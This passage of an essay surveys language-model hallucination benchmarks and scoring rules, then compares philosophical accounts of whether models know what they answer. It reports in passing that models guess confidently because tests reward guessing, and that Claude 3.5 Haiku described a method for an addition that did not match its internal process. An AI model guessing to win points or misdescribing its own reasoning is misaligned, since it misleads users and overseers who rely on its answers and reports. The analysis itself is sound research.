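Some of the errors have little to do with whether a model can tell what it remembers from what it makes up. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's earlier text had become part of its prompt.

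Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1 per cent without web search. That is hard to reconcile with the view that models do nothing but hallucinate, though the rates on *HalluHard* suggest that they don't reliably decline to answer when they don't know.

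Tests of slightly later models don't show that the problem has gone away. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' output against artificial reference worlds. On its hardest settings, GPT-5.5 had an average hallucination rate of 17.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8 per cent, both with reasoning. The older model o3 did slightly better, at 15.5 per cent. But the researchers chose these settings because several models had done badly on them, and an artificial world doesn't test facts that a model learned in training.

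### Tests that give credit for declining

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, more closely resembles the question about birthdays. According to CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, the test's main index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither for "I don't know", so a model that gets as many questions right as wrong scores zero.

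The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 34 wrong and declines 6, its hallucination rate is 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent, even though most of its answers are right.

The blogger karozieminski reports rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.5 didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually did not. All three were leading models in spring 2026, though their developers have since released newer ones. A difference this large between models of similar general ability suggests that the tendency to guess depends a good deal on how developers train them.

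Other tests can produce quite different rankings. *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate*, a post on the site dev.to, compares AA-Omniscience with a test by the company Vectara, which measures how often a model adds unsupported claims when it summarises a document. The small model GPT-5.4-nano ranked near the top of Vectara's test, with a rate of 3.1 per cent. A model can stick to a document without judging what it can recall, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that it would decline to give a stranger's birthday.

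### Why models keep guessing

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from answering and none from declining, so declining never raises its expected score. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models. Model A always signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates. Model B is the same, except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B will do better on most of the tests developers use to compare models. If both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and the other 40 have four options each, Model A would score 60 and Model B would score 70 on average. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much while the main tests reward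 guessing.

Forty random guesses at birthdays would gain only about a tenth of a point, so it seems unlikely that developers train models to guess birthdays for that reward. More plausibly, models develop a general habit of answering on questions where guesses often succeed, and then apply it to questions where guesses almost never do.

The researchers propose that tests state a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

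p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model does best by following the instruction. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, which would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.) The index in AA-Omniscience, which weighs right and wrong answers equally, corresponds to a target of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. The table gives the expected score for answering under each system:

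| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Changing the grading can make a model decline more often, but it can't by itself make the model better at picking which questions to decline. Cheang and colleagues show how this might limit the benefit. They trained Llama 3 to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers to others. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

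The figures for popular subjects allow a rough estimate of how much the training helps. Before it, Llama 3 got 52 of every 100 such questions right and 48 wrong. If it declined these questions at the same rates and its other answers stayed the same, it would afterwards get about 37 right and 16 wrong, and decline the other 47. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for errors, its score would fall from 52 to 37. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would rise from 4 to about 20. With a penalty of 3, it would rise from −92 to about −12, which is still worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question.

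## What counts as knowing an answer

Scoring rules can encourage a model to answer when it is probably right and to decline otherwise, but they don't settle whether its right answers are knowledge. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, offers several accounts of what knowing requires. Five cases help to compare them:

- Recall: a model answers "14 March" however someone words the question about Einstein's birthday.
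- Guess: a model gives a date for a stranger whom its training text never mentions, and the date happens to be right.
- Cue: the super-guesser picks the right finding for a chest X-ray from the wording of the question, without the X-ray.
- Unrecalled fact: a model has encoded the name of Love and Money's bassist but gives another name when asked.
- Sum: a model works out that 14159 + 26535 = 40694.

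Nearly all the accounts require belief. Many philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs, but the accounts are easier to compare if we assume for now that a model believes an answer when it gives that answer a much higher probability than the alternatives. The model then doesn't know the unrecalled fact on any of these accounts, because it favours a wrong name. This table gives the verdicts on the other cases:

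| Account | What knowing requires | Recall | Guess | Cue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | A true belief | Yes | No, because a guess isn't a belief | Yes | Yes |
| Justified true belief | A true belief held for a good reason | Yes, if repeated reports are a good reason | No | Disputed | Yes, if the working is sound |
| Reliabilism (Goldman) | A true belief from a process that usually produces true ones | Yes | No | Depends on how one describes the process | Yes, if the procedure rarely errs |
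| Sensitivity (Nozick) | A true belief that one wouldn't hold if it were false | Yes | No | No | Yes, with an extra condition |
| Safety (Sosa, Pritchard) | A true belief that could not easily have been wrong | Yes, if the answer survives small changes to the prompt | No | Only where the hints are dependable | Yes, if the procedure rarely errs |
| Virtue (Sosa) | A belief that is true because of the believer's skill | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
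| Virtue (Zagzebski) | A true belief reached by aiming at the truth | Only if a model can aim at the truth | No | No | Only if a model can aim at the truth |

### Beliefs and reasons

Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. He excludes lucky guesses because he thinks a belief can exist only within a system of related beliefs, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining Knowledge*. This exclusion works for a model that gives a different date each time it is asked for a stranger's birthday. It works less well for a model that confidently gives 3 July for every stranger, since that answer is right for one stranger in 365. Sartwell could reply that the date has no connection to anything else in the model, but a pupil's belief about Einstein's birthday may be almost as isolated.

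Most philosophers have therefore required a good reason as well. If asked for his reason, the pupil can say that he read the date somewhere. A model can write the same sentence, but the sentence may not describe how it got the answer. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, not the two pathways the researchers had found inside it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the wider debate, cites evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. A written justification may still help a user check the answer by showing that it follows from other facts, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own reason.

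In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed with two counterexamples that even a true belief held for a good reason may not be knowledge. In a later example of the same kind, which Fierro and colleagues retell, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that the field has a sheep in it. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing elsewhere in the field, out of sight. John has a reason for his belief, but it is true by luck.

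Language models can be right by luck without guessing at random. Suppose a politician has spent her career in Leeds, and the training text doesn't include her birthplace. A model correctly answers that she was born in Leeds because it associates her with the city. The association is real and often helpful, but the model would have given the same answer if she had been born in York, which would have been the same kind of error as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

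Systems that combine several programs can produce similar cases. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common designs blur the difference between what a system has observed and what it has generated. For example, one model might invent a person's date of birth and save it to a database, where a second model retrieves it as a record. If the date happens to be correct, the second model has a reason for its answer, but that reason has no connection to the person's actual birth.

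### The generality problem

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Under this account, called reliabilism, the pupil who has forgotten where he read the date can still be justified in believing it. The account can also be applied to a machine, because we can measure how often a process succeeds without needing reasons for its answers.

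However, we have to decide which process to measure. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed this objection in "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998). Each belief comes from a particular sequence of events that happens only once. Only types of process have success rates, and every sequence belongs to many types. When someone looks out of a window and recognises a maple, she is using her eyes, identifying a tree by its leaves and forming a belief in the afternoon, and these types of process are not equally reliable.

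Cheang and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 show how much the choice of process matters. Suppose the model correctly completes one of their sentences about a very popular subject. If the process is "completing sentences about facts from Wikidata", it succeeds 29 per cent of the time. If it is "completing such sentences about the most popular subjects", the rate is 52 per cent. If it is "completing this exact sentence with these weights, always choosing the most probable token", it succeeds every time, because the model gives the same answer on each run.

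Under the narrowest description, every true answer counts as reliable, including a lucky "3 July" from a model that always gives that date. A very broad description, such as "predicting the next token", puts Einstein's birthday and the stranger's in the same class. Two people may agree on every measurement of a model but choose different descriptions. One uses a broad description and claims that the model's right answers are luck because it makes so many errors, while the other uses a narrower one and says that it reliably knows famous birthdays.

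Conee and Feldman ask for a principled way to choose that also gives sensible verdicts. One option is to classify answers by the mechanism that produced them. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might do this by looking inside a model to distinguish recall from guessing. The familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found are a start, since they separate known names from unknown ones without anyone checking the particular answer.

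But the same mechanism can produce both knowledge and error. Of Llama 3's answers about the most popular subjects, 52 per cent were right and 14 per cent were associated errors, which depend heavily on the subject's name. If all the right answers came from the same mechanism as these errors, that mechanism would be right about 79 per cent of the time. Reliabilism doesn't specify whether that is reliable enough for knowledge. A mechanism's success rate can also change with its surroundings. MedGemma-27B-text, which never saw the X-rays, did very well when every finding it was asked about was present, but no better than chance when present and absent findings were balanced.

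I think the generality problem therefore leaves reliabilism usable but incomplete.

Anyone who cites a success rate as evidence for or against a model's knowledge has to specify the kind of question, the mechanism and the setting, and explain why those are the ones that matter.

### Answers that vary with the fact

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick gave an account that doesn't depend on counting successes. A person knows that something is so if:

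1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were false, she would not believe it;
4. if it were still true in slightly different circumstances, she would still believe it.

Nozick compares only situations in which the believer uses the same method. Philosophers call his third condition sensitivity, and a belief that meets his last two conditions tracks the truth.

Suppose Einstein had been born on 15 March. The official record would presumably have given that date, and biographers would have copied it. Their books and the web pages based on them would have been included in the training text, and training would have adjusted the weights to make "15 March" the probable answer. The model's answer therefore depends on his actual birthday, through a chain of records.

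The wording argument leaves out the chain from Einstein's birth to the model's weights. If Einstein had been born on another day, the question would have had the same wording, but the weights would have been different, and the answer depends on both. If the training data contains no information about a stranger, there is no such chain, so the model would have given the same answer if she had been born on another day.

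The chain can also fail for facts that the training text does mention. If writers repeat a misconception regardless of the truth, the model's answer will match what they wrote. The politician's supposed birthplace depends on her career, and the super-guesser's answer depends on the wording of the options rather than the state of the patient's lungs.

Sensitivity is harder to achieve for facts that can change. Suppose a model correctly names a country's prime minister. If she had resigned last night, the model would still name her, so its answer isn't sensitive. But the same is true of someone who read yesterday's newspaper, and most people would say that he knows who the prime minister is. In a similar example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would still believe this if the bag had snagged, yet he seems to know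 that it will get there. Sensitivity may therefore be too strict a requirement for knowledge.

The third condition rules nothing out in the case of the sum, because 14159 + 26535 could not have had a different answer, so the fourth condition has to separate calculation from luck. A model that can add would still reach 40694 if someone phrased the question differently, while a model that picked five digits at random almost certainly would not.

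### Answers that could not easily have been wrong

Sosa, and later Duncan Pritchard in *Epistemic Luck* (2005), replaced sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. The rubbish bag rarely snags, so the belief that it is in the basement is safe.

Safety is a useful test for language models because small changes sometimes alter their answers. If a model gives the right date a probability of 60 per cent and a program picks tokens according to the probabilities, the answer could easily have been wrong. Llama 3.1 correctly named Greenland's national animal six times in a row but no longer did so when Simhi and colleagues changed the introduction, so its right answer was less safe than those six successes suggested.

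A stable answer can cause the opposite problem. The model that gives 3 July as every stranger's birthday is right about a woman born on that day. It would give the same answer in similar circumstances, and her birthday would presumably be the same too, so the answer looks safe. Pritchard's later work deals with such cases by requiring that the same method couldn't easily have led to any false belief, including one about a different question. The model's method would give a wrong date for nearly every other stranger, so its answer fails this test. But the test requires deciding what counts as the same method, which brings back the generality problem.

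### Whether a very probable guess is knowledge

Suppose someone has one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Before she hears the result, she can be 99.9999 per cent sure that her ticket has lost, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know it. If she reads the winning number in a newspaper, she does know, even if newspapers misprint more than one winning number in a million. High probability therefore isn't enough for knowledge, and a somewhat less probable belief can count as knowledge.

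A model with no information about a stranger should answer "no" when asked whether she was born on 3 July, and it has a 99.7 per cent chance of being right. Suppose another model recalls famous people's birthdays correctly 99 per cent of the time. The second model has the better claim to knowledge, even though it is slightly less likely to be right, because the date it recalls depends on when the person was born. The first model would have answered "no" even if the stranger had been born on 3 July.

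Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, suggests another reason to deny that the "no" is knowledge. The model would answer "no" with equal confidence for each of the 365 days. Of these answers, 364 are true, and together they rule out every day except her birthday. A model that knew all 364 could work out the date by elimination, but this model can't.

A few philosophers accept that the ticket holder knows she has lost, and a simple reliabilist may have to agree. On most accounts, though, a guess isn't knowledge just because it is very likely to be right. This limits what tests with confidence targets can measure. With a target of 75 per cent, a model should answer "no" to the question about 3 July, and it will usually earn the point without knowing anything about the stranger.

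### Success through skill

Sosa's fuller account, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), compares a believer to an archer. A gust of wind may blow a skilful shot off course, and the arrow may hit the target only because a second gust blows it back. The shot is skilful and accurate, but not accurate because of the skill. Sosa holds that knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

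This clearly settles the cases of recall, the guess and the sum. The cue is harder, because the super-guesser does have a skill. It can predict which option the test writer made correct, and its success on the test comes from that. If the question is which finding a particular patient has, its success depends on the test writer having left hints, much as the archer's depends on the second gust.

Linda Zagzebski's version also requires the right motive. She imagines a judge who follows every proper procedure and convicts the wrong man because the evidence is false. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the guilty man is punished, but not because of the judge's virtue. For Zagzebski, knowledge has to come from acts that aim at the truth and reach it because they aim at it.

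It is unclear whether a language model can aim at the truth. DeVilling thinks post-training rewards the appearance of confidence instead. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because developers select outputs partly for factual accuracy. Such a function might be enough for Sosa, but it would not satisfy Zagzebski, because something can have a function without a motive, as a heart does.

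### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues turned five accounts of knowledge into definitions that researchers could apply to a language model. They first define two kinds of belief. A model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. It believes the statement in the stronger sense if it also believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it. The definitions of knowing are then:

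- True belief, after Sartwell: the statement is true, and the model believes it in the stronger sense.
- Justified true belief: the statement is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference provides an interpretable justification.
- Knowledge as a basic concept, after Timothy Williamson: the model's "knowledge bank" includes the statement.
- Virtue, after Zagzebski: the statement is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief.
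- Predictive accuracy, after J. L. Austin: the model probably has true belief, in the first sense, about the statement and its relevant consequences.

Some of these definitions differ from the philosophers' own views. Fierro and colleagues attribute the second to Nozick, although his account replaced justification with tracking. Williamson holds that people can know only what is true, but the third definition doesn't mention truth. The first is also too demanding for people, because it would require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

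The researchers illustrate the definitions with Llama 3 8B and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement and said that platypuses have fur. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore doesn't know the statement by the first definition. It does by the second, because it gave a sound explanation when asked, and by the fifth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of most mammals. Many people would make the same mistake, and we would hardly conclude that they don't know what a platypus is.

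Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated a plain-language version of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table shows the shares that the paper reports, counting 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement:

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
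|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

When asked whether language models know things now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes. Larger shares of both groups, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists, thought that language models could know things in theory. Few rejected the idea that something non-human can know, so most of the doubt was about language models in particular.

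The survey is small, so 11 per cent of the philosophers is only about six people. It also dates from 2024, and opinions may have changed since. Its most useful result may be that both groups liked the virtue definition, which is among the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how to tell whether a model's prediction is an act of intellectual virtue. Researchers who measure a model's "knowledge" usually check whether it completes true statements correctly. This test is closer to the definitions that most of the philosophers didn't accept.

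### Whether a language model has beliefs

If language models have no beliefs, they fail the first condition of nearly every account of knowledge. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth, so it is a category mistake to credit them with human-like knowledge. They propose a separate word, "knowledgeS", for the structured text that models produce.

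Goddu, Noë and Thompson reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs don't know anything* by comparing a language model to a map or an abacus. A map doesn't know the way home, because it is a tool with nowhere to go, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. They also argue that prediction can't provide an understanding of causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without realising that it comes from a traffic light outside.

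The point about causes matters more for some questions than others. A pupil can know Einstein's birthday without understanding what would have changed it. The comparison with tools is harder to answer, but it applies equally to recall, the guess and the sum, and would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. So it doesn't support the claim that a model's right answers are luck, and a sceptic who relies on it is making a different argument from the one about wording.

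Millière and Buckner describe several views on whether models have beliefs. Some philosophers treat talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think there are strong reasons to believe that models represent the world internally, but doubt that these representations are stable enough to be beliefs. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized" attitudes that resemble beliefs without requiring a human-like mind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest, arguing that it is literally true that chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.

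Millière and Buckner also describe a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that a model can do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. The training objective shaped the model but doesn't fully describe what it does. Rejecting this inference removes one quick argument against the view that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do.

Researchers would also need a way to detect beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state should count as belief-like only if it is accurate and coherent, the same method can read it in different subject areas, and the model uses it to produce its answers. They conclude that current methods don't meet this standard. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that anyone can yet measure a model's degree of belief. A model's stated confidence varies from run to run, the spread of repeated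 answers depends on settings the user chooses, and the probability of a token isn't the probability that a statement is true. This last point is a problem for the earlier working assumption that a high-probability answer is a belief.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether confidence responds properly to evidence, which is one feature of belief. They gave GPT-3.5 science questions alone, with a supporting passage, or with text that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory.

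| What the model received | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 67.0% | 85.1% |
| A supporting passage | 84.1% | 94.3% |
| A right answer reached by luck | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| An irrelevant passage | 53.0% | 71.4% |

The model used the lucky text as successfully as the real passage. Its stated confidence didn't rise, but two other measures of its confidence rose slightly. Irrelevant text lowered both accuracy and confidence, though it should have affected neither. In this test, the model's confidence was only loosely connected to the quality of its reasons, though much newer models may behave differently.

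*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt by testing 12 language models on a paradox noted by the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something normally expresses belief in it. The models mostly recognised this oddity, and they accepted such sentences far more often when a character was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But their judgements as listeners didn't match what they would say as speakers, and their written reasoning often recalled a rule about Moore's paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The findings show that fluent talk about belief is poor evidence that a model has beliefs, though they don't show that models lack them.

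Knowledge may not always require belief, however. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who insists that he has never learned any English history. When pressed to guess, he correctly gives the year Elizabeth I died, which he once learned but has forgotten learning. Radford argued that the man knows the date even though he doesn't believe his answer. If so, a model might know a fact it recalls only with low confidence. But the bassist's name is a weaker case, because the model, unlike Radford's man, gives the wrong answer when asked.

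DeVilling avoids the issue by assessing outputs instead of minds. In his view, "Your package arrives Tuesday" is an unjustified assertion if the system has no tracking data, whether or not it has beliefs. This is enough to decide whether to trust an answer, but not whether the model knows it.

### Weaker kinds of knowledge

Other philosophers accept that models may lack ordinary human knowledge but argue that they have something less demanding. Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent view of how one came to be right. A dog can know where its bowl is without a view of its own reliability. A model that correctly outputs Einstein's birthday from its training would be a candidate for animal knowledge, if it can have beliefs at all.

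Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning the ability to perform tasks. They ask how far this could develop into the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Goddu and colleagues object in a reply letter that psychologists use "instrumental" for what an animal learns from the effects of its own actions, and that predicting text doesn't provide such knowledge.

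Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues for tacit knowledge, using an account that Martin Davies published in 1990. It lies between a rule that a programmer wrote into a system and behaviour that merely fits a rule. Davies set three conditions:

1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. Inputs that concern the same fact lead to their outputs through a common internal cause.
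3. Those inputs share some internal property that engages this cause.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If one internal structure produces all these answers, changing that structure should change them all, whereas if the network has memorised the answer to each question separately, changing one answer should not affect the others. Both kinds of network could give identical answers, so only an intervention would reveal whether a network has tacit knowledge.

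Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the two representations share nothing that would reliably engage the same cause. Budding replies that language models place similar inputs close together in their internal vector space, and that this closeness can reliably engage the same cause. She also cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a stored fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the change also affected answers to reworded questions.

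This account explains several of the earlier findings. The model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one fixed biography per person could recite an employer's name but rarely answer a question about it, so its responses to different wordings lacked a common cause. Training on varied biographies seems to have produced one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied began by memorising sums and ended with a single procedure for nearly all of them. But in Shi's experiments, models that learned a new fact often failed to use it in two-hop questions, which shows that a common cause may cover only some of a fact's uses.

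Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge amounts to knowledge in any stronger sense. That caution is justified, because Davies's conditions don't require truth. A network that researchers have edited to place the Eiffel Tower in another city could meet all three. Tacit knowledge describes how a network holds an answer. It contradicts the claim that networks have no basis for their answers, but it doesn't establish that a network knows the answer it holds.

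### What a user can learn from a model

A user may learn something from a model even if the model doesn't know it, just as people learn the temperature from thermometers. Human speakers can also pass on what they don't believe. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Lackey argues that the pupils can still come to know what she tells them. If Lackey is right, a model's lack of beliefs would not by itself prevent people from learning from it.

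Whether the user knows an answer then depends on how she forms her own belief. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 34 wrong ones. A user who believes every answer will be right about 64 per cent of the time. The model may be very reliable about Einstein's birthday, but she would have been just as ready to believe an invented date for a stranger's. On a reliabilist or safety account, she may therefore fail to know Einstein's birthday even if the model knows it.

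She can improve her method by asking only about well-documented facts or by checking the sources. But if she trusts a model because of its record, she also has to decide whether the relevant record is its answers in general, its answers about dates or its answers about famous people. Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that, for this kind of reason, the generality problem faces everyone, not just reliabilists.

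A user can also know more than the model. The user has strong grounds for believing a theorem if a computer has checked the proof in Lean and a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. Those grounds don't depend on whether the model that wrote the proof understood it or has any beliefs.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a model can reliably pass on information that people have already established, but has no reflective grasp of why it is true. Hila worries that users who accept its answers without understanding them may gradually lose that grasp too. How much they lose depends on the question. Someone who learns Einstein's birthday from a trustworthy source has little more to understand, but someone who knows only that a computer accepted a proof still doesn't know why the theorem is true.
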